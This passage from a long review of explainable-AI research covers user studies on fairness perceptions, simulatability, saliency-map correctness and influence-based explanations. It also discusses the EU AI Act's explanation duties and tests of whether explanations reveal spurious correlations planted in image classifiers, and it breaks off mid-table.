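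Case-based explanations again seemed less fair than some others, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.06 and 0.08, after adjusting for people's existing attitudes). The workers' comments suggest this was because the matching cases could give a prediction only weak support. One defendant's explanation cited 22 people with identical records, of whom only slightly more than half had reoffended. For 16 per cent of the test cases, most of the matching people in the training data had the opposite outcome to the model's prediction. This could happen because the model was a logistic regression, which fits one set of weights to all the records and doesn't look up matching people.

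These experiments don't show that people dislike training-level explanations in general, because both used similar cases without estimating which records had influenced the prediction. The input influence explanations in the study by Dodge and colleagues gave every defendant the same list of weights, so they weren't saliency maps. Neither study compared an accurate account of the training records' influence with an accurate saliency map.

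### When a lower fairness rating is a good sign

Choosing the explanation that makes decisions seem fairest would be a mistake. If a model discriminates, a good explanation should make people less satisfied with it. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of the research, reports that explanations made a news recommendation system seem fairer, but that perceived fairness fell when explanations helped people understand an uneven distribution.

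*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) studied how people responded to visual explanations of decisions on loan applications. When the model was biased, people who understood the explanation better trusted the model less. The researchers then tested whether people lost trust because they noticed the bias rather than because the explanation confused them. They made one visualisation more explicit, made the model fairer, and varied how noticeable the bias was while keeping comprehension high.

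More detail can also lead people to support a model they shouldn't. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) gave people explanations of a biased model with three different amounts of distracting or incomplete information. The fullest version added charts of a candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates from the training data. The result is a warning for anyone who wants to add training examples to an explanation, although this version doesn't isolate the effect of the profiles because it added the charts at the same time.

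Ratings also don't show whether an explanation changes what people do. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) had 48 people make parole decisions without help, with AI help, and with AI help plus explanations based on definitions of fairness. It reports that the explanations made the decisions fairer. The fairness of decisions is a better outcome to measure than a feeling of fairness, but the study concerns the people who make decisions. A prisoner who is refused parole may need a different explanation.

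### Describing the training data to lay people

Affected people could also get a description of the whole training set instead of an explanation of one decision. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) adapted datasheets, standard documents that describe a dataset for specialists. Their version used questions and answers about how the data was collected and labelled, whom it covered, what it was suitable for and what problems it had. After interviewing 17 people, they removed the questions about the dataset's creators, funding and maintenance, which participants understood but didn't find useful.

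They then showed 27 people descriptions for four imaginary systems. The data for bail decisions and facial expression recognition had obvious problems, such as small samples and poor racial or gender balance. The data for university admissions and speech recognition were fairly balanced. The table gives the median scores.

| Measure | Lowest and highest possible | Balanced data | Data with problems |
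|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 6–42 | 31 | 26.5 |
| Fairness of the system | 4–28 | 22.5 | 17.5 |

The differences were statistically significant, but they may not all come from the descriptions. People might trust a computer less with bail than with speech recognition whatever the data looked like, and Anik and Bunt didn't test the same system with both kinds of data. They also didn't include a group without a description. The interviews are more convincing evidence that the descriptions mattered, since 22 of the 27 interviewees said the contents had affected their trust, and some pointed to particular imbalances. The other five trusted the systems more just because somebody had provided an explanation, which a company with bad data could exploit.

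Two-thirds of the participants found the demographic information most influential. One imagined being an Indian applicant rejected by a system whose training data contained only 1 per cent Indians. That would be a good reason to ask for a review, but it wouldn't show that the imbalance had caused the rejection. Most participants thought the descriptions helped them judge fairness to some extent. Three experts also wanted to know which factors had affected the decision.

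Four of the nine machine learning experts thought that people without their training would struggle with the descriptions. The beginners mostly said the descriptions were easy to follow, but nobody tested whether they had understood them correctly. Anik and Bunt (2023) acknowledge in a later position paper, *Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Consequences of Training Dataset Explanations*, that explaining training data can also cause harm.

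### What the law requires

Some laws gave people a right to information about automated decisions before the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Binns and colleagues mention the EU's data protection regulation, which requires meaningful information about the logic behind certain decisions, and the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires lenders to give reasons for refusing a loan. As they describe it, neither requirement specifies which of the four explanation styles an organisation should use.

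Article 86 of the AI Act is more specific. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and decisions about promotion at work, but not car insurance, so Sarah would have no claim under this article.

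Article 86 doesn't mention saliency maps or training examples. An organisation could use an input-level explanation to help identify the main elements of a decision, but it would also have to explain what its staff did with the system's output. A list of influential training records would rarely help with either task.

Article 53 requires companies that provide general-purpose models, such as large language models, to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. It doesn't cover individual decisions. The European Commission's template for the summary covers the main data collections and the web domains that supplied the most material. A newspaper might learn from this that a company had copied its website, but not whether a particular article was in the data or had influenced an answer.

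The duty to publish a summary has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duty began. Under the Act as adopted, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems. Article 86 has little effect without the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

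Regulators can ask for more than the public can. Annex IV of the Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, which must cover the origin, selection and labelling of the training data where relevant. This documentation resembles the datasheets that Anik and Bunt adapted, but it is meant for the authorities. It describes the dataset as a whole and need not include measurements of how single records influenced the model.

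### One word for several kinds of explanation

In *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, Yao (2021) argues that people use the word "explanation" for several things that we should judge by different standards. Yao starts from a theory of causes in which, roughly, X causes Y if changing X would change Y or its probability. An explanation should therefore identify something we could change to get the effect we care about, and different people want to change different things.

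Yao distinguishes four kinds of explanation. A diagnostic explanation identifies what inside a model led to a particular output, and Yao counts saliency maps, LIME and Shapley values as diagnostic. An expectation explanation describes how a model behaves in general. An explication makes an output understandable to a particular person. A role explanation concerns whether and how an organisation should use the model at all.

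This fits much of what people asked for. Schmude's participants who saw high risks wanted role explanations, which no improvement in saliency maps would have provided. Article 86 requires a role explanation and the main elements of the decision, in a form the person can understand. In Beaudouin's example, the driver needs an explication and the engineer needs a diagnosis.

But the scheme has no obvious place for training data attribution. Yao associates diagnosis with changing a particular trained model, and expectation with changing its architecture. A developer who deletes a training record and retrains does neither, but still wants to explain one output. Yao mentions that training on different datasets changes how a model classifies, and doesn't claim that the four kinds of explanation are complete. The developers in the survey would need at least one more kind, and perhaps several, since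 deleting a record and correcting its label can have very different effects.

Several kinds of explanation can be acceptable, but satisfying the audience isn't enough. Yao insists that an explication must match what the model actually does. A case-based explanation of a logistic regression can fail this test even if the reader finds it perfectly clear. The extra detail in the "trust junk" experiment is a more serious example because it led people to support a model they had good reason to reject.

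## Whether explanations help people predict a model and work with it

An explanation can help someone predict what a model will do, help them make better decisions with the model's advice, or only make them feel that they understand it. These effects don't always occur together. For example, a doctor might predict a model's diagnoses perfectly and still not know which are right. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), user studies of explanations typically measure how well people do a task, whether they know when to trust the model, or how much they say they understand and trust it.

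### Testing whether people can predict a model

A model is simulatable if a person can predict its outputs on new inputs. In a forward simulation test, people see an input and predict the model's output. In a counterfactual simulation test, they see an input with the model's output, and then predict what the model will do with an altered version of the input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both tests. Their forward test had four steps:

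1. People study 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's predictions.
2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predict the model's output for the same new inputs again.

The benefit of the explanations is the accuracy in step 4 minus the accuracy in step 2. The new inputs come without explanations, because an explanation can reveal the model's prediction. LIME, for example, displays the probability the model assigns to its prediction.

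The test inputs are also balanced so that the model is right on half of them. Hase and Bansal's model for film reviews was right 81 per cent of the time. Someone who ignored the model and always gave the correct label would therefore predict its outputs with 81 per cent accuracy on an ordinary sample, but 50 per cent on a balanced one.

Thirty-two students with some training in computer science or statistics made 2,166 predictions about two kinds of model. One classified film reviews, and the other used census records to classify whether a person earned more than $50,000. The students saw one of five kinds of explanation. Anchor gives a rule that almost guarantees the same prediction whenever the rule applies. The decision boundary method shows a series of edits to the input, the last of which changes the prediction. A prototype model compares the input with stored cases, gives it the class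 of the closest one and shows that case. The fourth kind was LIME, and the fifth combined the other four. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
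| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |

The first two columns and the last two divide the same answers in different ways. Only LIME on income records (p = 0.014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032) produced statistically significant changes. With twenty comparisons, we would expect about one to be significant by chance even if no explanation helped. The estimates are also imprecise, since the true gain from LIME on income records could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 points. No group repeated the steps without explanations, so a second look at the examples might have helped by itself. The study therefore gives only weak evidence that any method works, but it can't show that the others are useless.

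One of the failures shows why a correct explanation may not help. The model classified a review as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. Anchor's rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it gave no information about the altered one. The model classified the altered review as negative, but people predicted this in only 7 of 13 responses after seeing explanations.

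Memory may be another obstacle. Hase and Bansal's students couldn't look back at the examples while making predictions, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned. *VisionLogic* (2025) avoids this problem in its prediction test by letting people look back at the training examples.

### Maps that are correct by construction

Saliency maps might fail to help people just because the maps are inaccurate. Two experiments tested this by replacing real maps with artificial ones.

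Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, gave people with machine learning experience two tasks. In one, participants chose the better of two models that were supposed to detect trains and buses, mostly for individual images. The researchers had trained one of these models on wrong labels, so it actually detected cars, vans and trucks. In the other task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's answer.

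Some participants saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps. Others saw "oracle" maps, which the researchers drew using simple rules so that most images with the same right answer had the same pattern of highlighting. The oracle maps give a rough upper limit on what highlighting could achieve.

| Maps shown | Choosing the better model | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
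| SmoothGrad, while learning only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, throughout | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, while learning only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, throughout | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, while learning only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, throughout | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the group without maps was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The largest difference was a drop among people who saw SmoothGrad maps throughout the model-choosing task. But judging from the percentages, each group had only six or seven people, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of ten points. The experiment is better evidence that people don't automatically understand a helpful map, because even the oracle groups made many mistakes and interpreted the simple patterns in very different ways.

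The maps also affected what people noticed. In the first task, 42 per cent of those with oracle maps mentioned that one model reacted to cars or other vehicles, compared with 17 per cent of those without maps. In the second, 83 per cent of those without maps noticed that the model never changed a negative answer when the image was blurred, compared with only 13 per cent of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps. Im and colleagues suggest that people who had a map for every image concentrated on reading each one and missed the simple pattern.

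A larger experiment, reported in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), varied how correct the maps were. In it, 200 people saw wavy lines and predicted whether an AI would put each in class A or B. The AI was actually a rule that put lines with an added peak in A and lines with an added valley in B. Random peaks and valleys of similar size hid the added one, so people needed the highlighting to find it. They practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback.

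The added peak or valley covered 30 of the line's 200 points. For some groups, the researchers moved the highlighting sideways so it covered only part of the correct region.

| Share of the highlighting in the right place | Average accuracy | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would get 50 per cent of the answers right. When the maps were 70 per cent correct, they still highlighted about 21 of the 30 relevant points, but no participant got more than three-quarters of the answers right. Reducing correctness further had little effect. The difference between 100 and 85 per cent correctness was too uncertain to interpret, so the study can't show how much a small improvement in correctness helps.

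With perfect maps, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 80 per cent of the answers correctly, while many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could state the rule. The other 11 may have used the highlighting without working out the rule, or may have been unable to put it into words. Real saliency methods make more varied errors than a sideways shift, and real models rarely follow such a simple rule. But the experiment gives good reason to think that maps need to be correct to help with this kind of task, and that correctness is not enough.

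How much a saliency map helps also depends on the task. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested saliency methods on 1,150 people in three scenarios and found that the methods' usefulness varied widely. Fel writes in his thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), that such maps were enough to reveal biases in simple settings but didn't help in complex ones.

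Other explanation formats may work better. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations that gave either a single changed value or a range of values. Only the ranges significantly improved both understanding and trust compared with no explanation. A range may help because it covers many inputs, whereas a single changed value, like Anchor's rule about "bittersweet", may not apply to the next input.

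Trials with people are slow, so some researchers test explanations on an algorithm that stands in for a human reader. Im and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues (2022) in which such an algorithm and real people got similar results, and LIME helped both. But one of the study's tasks involved only two variables, and a picture can't distract or mislead an algorithm in the way it can a person.

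Automatic measures can also conflict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) compares three kinds of text highlighting: single words, pairs of words, and pairs of phrases. Pairs of phrases can show that a model connected "the most populous county in the USA" in a claim with "Los Angeles County" in the evidence. They did best on most measures, but highlighting everything the model relied on conflicted with matching what human annotators had marked as relevant. Selecting explanations by their agreement with people may therefore produce less faithful ones.

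### Deciding whether the model is right

Predicting a model's answer is different from knowing when to accept it. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people and 11 experts to judge whether an image classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Of the lay people, 161 saw photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 categories, and 159 saw photographs of 120 dog breeds.

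Everyone saw the photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence. One group got nothing else, and each of the others got one kind of help:

- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the classifier's score
- a heatmap from a separate network that finds the most prominent object and ignores the classifier
- the three training images with the predicted label that were nearest to the photograph, measured by the classifier's internal features

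The classifier got a third of the photographs right, and another third were ordinary photographs it got wrong. The rest were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them very slightly to make the classifier fail. The table gives the percentage of lay people's judgments that were correct. The figures for adversarial images are approximate because they are calculated from the other two columns.

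| Help given | ImageNet, all | Natural | Adversarial | Dogs, all | Natural | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 73.2 | 71 | 61.7 | 58.3 | 68 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 73.9 | 70 | 60.6 | 58.5 | 65 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 73.4 | 75 | 56.7 | 55.7 | 59 |
| Prominent object | 72.1 | 72.3 | 72 | 61.7 | 58.9 | 67 |
| Nearest training images | 76.1 | 76.6 | 75 | 57.2 | 56.7 | 58 |

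On ImageNet, people shown the nearest training images did significantly better than those shown Grad-CAM or the prominent-object map. The three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly, even though the prominent-object map contained no information about the classifier. So there is little reason to think that the information about the classifier in Grad-CAM heatmaps helped people judge its answers.

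On dogs, the nearest images and Extremal Perturbation both made people significantly worse at judging labels. Every group would have done better by rejecting every label, which would have been right two-thirds of the time. Most lay people can't tell similar breeds apart, and the nearest images often showed a breed almost identical to the right one.

The nearest images also made people more willing to accept the classifier's labels. On natural dog photographs, they raised the share of correct labels that people accepted from 75.1 to 79.6 per cent, but lowered the share of wrong labels that people rejected from 41.7 to 33.0 per cent. If p is the share of labels that are correct, the change in accuracy is about

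4.4p − 8.7(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is above roughly 0.66. In the experiment, half of the labels on natural photographs were correct, so accuracy fell. In the original collection of dog photographs, about 77 per cent of the labels are correct.

Nguyen and colleagues also reweighted the results to match how often each kind of natural photograph occurs in the original collections. On dogs, people shown the nearest images then did best, at 82.9 per cent. A rule that accepts a label whenever the classifier's confidence is at least 50 per cent scored 81.1, higher than people with heatmaps or no help. On ImageNet, the corresponding rule scored 80.8 per cent, people without help 84.8 and the best heatmap group 88.8. The value of an explanation depends partly on how often the model is wrong, because an explanation that makes people more trusting will look helpful whenever the model is usually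 right.

The experts were doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and they judged only ImageNet photographs. The six who saw the nearest images were right 76.7 per cent of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68.0 per cent of the time. The first group was more accurate on both natural photographs (78.5 against 67.3 per cent) and adversarial ones (73.4 against 69.6 per cent). But with so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance.

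Common automatic scores check whether a heatmap falls on the object that people have marked in the photograph. These scores were a poor guide to people's accuracy, with a correlation of at most 0.22 and close to zero in most cases.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts diagnosed skin conditions and lay people played blackjack with advice from a model. For each decision, they recorded how they had used the model, because accuracy alone can't show whether people used its advice or ignored it.

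### Similar examples and influential examples

Nguyen and colleagues chose the ImageNet images by similarity and never tested whether removing them from the training data would change the classifier's answer, so their result doesn't support influence methods. Even a perfect match can have no influence, as with the record at (0, 3), whose label the ridge regression model already fitted exactly.

The nearest images probably helped simply by giving people information about birds. In one case, the classifier labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, and the nearest lorikeets had a pattern of blue and orange that the bird in the photograph lacked. A field guide could have provided the same information. Everyone, including the group without help, had also seen three random training images with the predicted label before each question, so the benefit came from seeing examples that were more relevant rather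 than from seeing training data at all. Similarly, for text, Sun's thesis reports that people who checked an AI's fact-checking verdicts generally considered the evidence itself the most reliable source.

Showing people influential examples raises another problem, because nobody can read thousands of them. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, studied how to choose a small set. The examples with the highest influence scores are often outliers or near copies of one another. To measure how well a set represents an output, they try to rebuild the gradient of the loss on that output, g, from the gradients gᵢ of the chosen examples:

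score = (average of ‖g‖²) / (average of ‖g − Σ tᵢgᵢ‖²)

The weights tᵢ can't be negative and must add up to 1. The score is in decibels, where 0 means the error is as large as the gradient and every 10 decibels is a factor of ten.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned three language models with up to about a billion parameters and chose sets of ten examples. Sets with the highest scores from an approximate influence function got −22.9 decibels, compared with −2.6 for random sets and −0.1 for sets with the least influence. The keyword search BM25 got +22.2.

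This result may be weaker evidence against influence methods than it appears, because the score partly measures the size of the gradients. Suppose the gradient to rebuild is 1 and the only chosen example has a gradient of 10 in the same direction. Its weight must be 1, so the squared error is 81 and the score is −19 decibels. An example with a gradient of 0.01 gets a squared error of 0.98 and a score of about +0.1 decibels, although it contributes almost nothing. The least influential sets may score higher than the others just because their gradients are tiny.

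Schoenegger and Roth checked their score by training a model for one step on each set and measuring whether the original output became more likely. For sets scoring above 0 decibels, the score correlated fairly well with this effect (0.58), but across all sets the correlation was only 0.09. Every set of ten chosen using gradients scored below 0, so these low scores are weak evidence that influential examples make bad explanations.

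Sets scored higher when they were also chosen for how well they represent the 100 highest-ranked examples. The score of BM25's sets rose from 22 to 30 decibels. The influence-based sets also improved, but still scored below random ones. Schoenegger and Roth did not test any of these sets on people, and say that showing their usefulness would take dedicated user studies.

None of the trials described so far gave people training examples chosen by estimated influence. Pezeshkpour and colleagues showed students influential reviews, but asked them to look for planted words, not to predict the model's answers or decide whether to accept them.

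The usual simulatability test is also poorly suited to influence-based explanations. Datasets A and B produce the same function, so the difference between their deletion effects can't help anyone predict what the trained model will do with a new input. In a fairer test, people would predict how the model would change if certain records were removed, and researchers would then retrain it without those records to check. For decisions people make with a model's help, a trial could compare showing them random, similar and influential examples.

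### Ratings and performance

People's ratings of an explanation are much easier to collect than tests of what they can do with it, but they are often a poor substitute. In Hase and Bansal's study, students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for whether it showed why the model gave its answer. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in prediction accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The combined explanation got some of the highest ratings in both tasks, but didn't clearly help people predict either model.

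In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, 37 per cent of the people shown the least correct maps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although that group predicted barely better than chance. Among people shown fully correct maps, 59 per cent agreed. Ratings were related to performance mainly in this second group, and even there mostly among people who predicted well, so the ratings were least informative for people who had misunderstood the AI.

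In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) relied on ratings alone. They trained image classifiers in three ways: normally, on adversarial images, and on adversarial images with an extra step that smooths the network's internal feature maps. Then 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated gradient maps for 20 images from each kind of classifier on a scale of 1 to 5. The students didn't know which kind of classifier each map came from.

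| Training | Map gives enough information | Trust in the classification | Accuracy on clothing images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.08 | 2.02 | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80.3% | 80.8% |

In a direct comparison, 58 per cent of the students found the maps from the smoothed classifier the easiest to understand. They described the maps from normal training as too noisy. The cleaner maps may well be better in some respects, since they changed less when Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the images. But nobody asked the students to predict a classifier's answer or find its mistakes. The network whose classifications the students trusted most was wrong about twice as often on ordinary images as the one they trusted least.

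## Whether explanations help people find faults learned in training

A classifier can pass every test its developer runs and still depend on something it shouldn't, as the horse classifier depended on source tags. A heatmap led Lapuschkin's group to those tags, but one success doesn't show how often people would find such a fault, or how often they would suspect one in a model that had none. To measure this, researchers plant a fault in a model and check whether explanations expose it.

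### Four bugs in an image classifier

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) sorted bugs by whether they arise in the training data, the model's parameters or the input at the time of use. They tested 15 saliency methods on four bugs. For the two in the training data, they used a small network that distinguishes birds from dogs.

| Bug | Where it arises | How they made it | What the maps showed |
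|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious background | Training data | Put every bird on a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | Strong highlighting of the background |
| Mislabelled examples | Training data | Flipped the labels of 10 per cent of the images | Much the same picture with the right or wrong label |
| Reset weights | Parameters | Replaced learned weights with random ones, from the top layer down | No change for Guided Backpropagation and similar methods |
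| Unfamiliar input | Input | Gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other things | Often a picture like that from a suitable network |

Saliency did best when the fault was reliance on a spurious background. The network had learned the backgrounds well enough to tell empty skies from empty forests with 97 per cent accuracy. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the background, using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. Two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08, but they scored highest, at 0.89 and 0.98, when the researchers weighted the ideal map by the method's own map of the empty background. The ranking therefore depends heavily on which ideal map is used, though most methods highlighted the background by either measure.

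For mislabelled examples, the researchers compared two maps of the same training image, one from a network trained with the right label and one from a network trained with the wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so the maps would hardly help a developer find wrong labels. The similarity is not surprising, because a dog covers the same pixels whether it is labelled "dog" or "bird".

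The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and saliency maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the model for sale. These are the median ratings:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bug | 4 | 4 | 3 |
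| Spurious background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Mislabelled training examples | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People firmly rejected the model trained on mislabelled data, but overwhelmingly because its predictions were wrong. They also relied on predictions to reject models whose weights had been reset or that were given unfamiliar inputs. For the model trained with spurious backgrounds, most people noticed that the maps didn't highlight what they expected, but their ratings varied widely and some still recommended it. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may have relied on predictions because they already knew about dogs. Someone who doesn't know how to read X-rays couldn't judge a model's diagnoses this way.

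### Three kinds of explanation on the same flawed models

The spurious backgrounds were visible in the test images. A developer who doesn't know which spurious feature a model has learned may have only images without that feature. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem with saliency maps, concept scores and influence functions.

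Their main task was to sort hand X-rays into five age groups. To plant a fault, they altered the training X-rays of one group, children before puberty. They either pasted on a hospital tag reading "MGH", added vertical stripes or blurred the background. The tag and the stripes are easy to see, but the blur is not. They planted the same signals in knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

To check that a model relied on the signal, they took images that it did not already place in the affected class and computed

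spurious score = share of these images that switch to the affected class when the signal is added

They called a model flawed if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class. Three measures then compared the saliency maps:

- The known-signal measure compares a flawed model's map of an image that has the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high score is good.
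- The unknown-signal measure compares the maps that a flawed and a normal model give for an image without the signal. A high score means that the fault is likely to go unnoticed.
- The false-alarm measure compares the maps that a flawed and a normal model give for an image with the signal. A high score means that a developer might suspect a normal model.

The table gives the structural similarities for X-rays of hands. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

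| Measure | Signal | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Unknown signal | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Normal model's map against the ideal map | Tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

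All four methods highlighted the tag when a flawed model relied on it, and the results for stripes were similar. None did well on the blur, so a saliency map would do little to confirm a developer's suspicion that a model relied on it.

The last row shows that normal models' maps also matched the ideal map of the tag moderately well, even though these models ignore the tag. On dogs, the plain gradient matched it better for normal models (0.76) than for flawed ones (0.71). A developer who sees a highlighted tag therefore can't conclude that the model uses it. A much better test is to add the tag to other images and check whether the model's answers change, as the spurious score does.

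The unknown-signal scores are harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that maps of ordinary images don't reveal reliance on the tag. But they define a low score to mean that the flawed and normal models give different maps, and three of the four methods scored below 0.4. We would need to compare the maps from two normal models to know whether the fault or random variation between training runs caused this difference. Even if the fault caused it, a developer usually has only one model and nothing to compare it with, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

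Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticise the measures themselves. In their test on simple shapes, a perfect heatmap made by hand scored 1.00 on the known-signal measure, while pure noise scored 0.965. Adebayo's group had found almost no similarity between random images, so the problem may depend on the kind of image and noise. Even so, these scores mean little without a baseline for the images being tested.

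### Concept scores and influence functions

The concept method was TCAV, which trains a linear probe on examples that a person has collected of some concept, such as X-rays with a tag. It then measures how fast the score s for a class rises as the activations a(x) move in the probe's direction v:

sensitivity = ∇s(a(x)) · v

When the researchers tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV showed that the flawed models relied on it and did not flag normal models. It detected the blur poorly, even when they tested for it. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between flawed and normal models. TCAV can therefore confirm that a model relies on a visible signal, but only if someone already suspects that signal.

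When influence functions were applied to a flawed model's prediction for an X-ray with a tag, the training images ranked most influential tended to have tags too. Adebayo and colleagues argue that a developer would have to pick a tagged X-ray to see this pattern, so using influence functions also requires knowing what to look for.

A linear model shows why. Let x₁ describe the bones and let x₂ be 1 if there is a tag and 0 if there isn't. With a squared loss, the dot product of the gradients for a test image x and a training image x′ is

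4ee′(x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′)

where e and e′ are the model's errors on the two images. If the test image has no tag, x₂ is 0 and the tag term disappears. Suppose the errors are equal and x₁ is 1 in every image. A tagged and an untagged training image then get the same score for an untagged test image, but the tagged one scores twice as high if the test image has a tag. An influence function also corrects for curvature, which can bring the tag back in indirectly if tags and bone features vary together.

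However, a developer who happens to inspect an image from the affected class might notice the signal without having suspected it. All the training X-rays of children before puberty had the tag, so any training images listed from that group will have it, even if the test X-ray doesn't. Similarly, Bacha and George's misclassified sheep had no red square, but its most influential training images did.

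The researchers also measured what share of the most influential training images came from the same class as the test image. This share went up when the model relied on a spurious signal. Because people sometimes treat a high share as a sign that the explanation is good, this could make a flawed model look more trustworthy.

The researchers trained a linear model to imitate each network and computed influence on that linear model. Its outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's, so the results may not hold exactly for the network itself.

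### The study of 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for deployment, again on a scale from 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and did not tell the other. People saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, in a control condition, only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

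| Explanation | Normal model, blind | Normal model, told | Flawed model, blind | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No explanation led the blind group to reject the flawed model. Among people who knew about possible signals, only those given TCAV scores rejected it, with a median of 2.

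The explanations were still of some use. In the blind group, the flawed model's median rating was 3 with each of the three explanations, compared with 4 with predictions alone, and these differences were statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the median was also one point lower for the flawed model than for the normal one, which could be enough to make a careful developer investigate. With the influential training images, the median was 3 for both models in both groups, so the images did not help people tell the models apart and may simply have made them more doubtful about any model.

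In the control group, people who knew about possible signals but saw only predictions gave the flawed model a higher median rating than the normal one. This is hard to explain except by chance or by the flawed model's predictions looking better. Small differences between the other medians may be just as unreliable.

### Information that people cannot see

Explanations may contain evidence of a fault even when people don't notice it. To test this, Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human reader with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 flawed and 100 normal models to recognise simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations of 70 models of each kind, then used it to classify the remaining 60 models as flawed or normal from one explanation at a time. Guessing would be right half the time.

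| Images | Planted signal | Integrated Gradients maps | Influential examples from TracIn | Extracted concepts |
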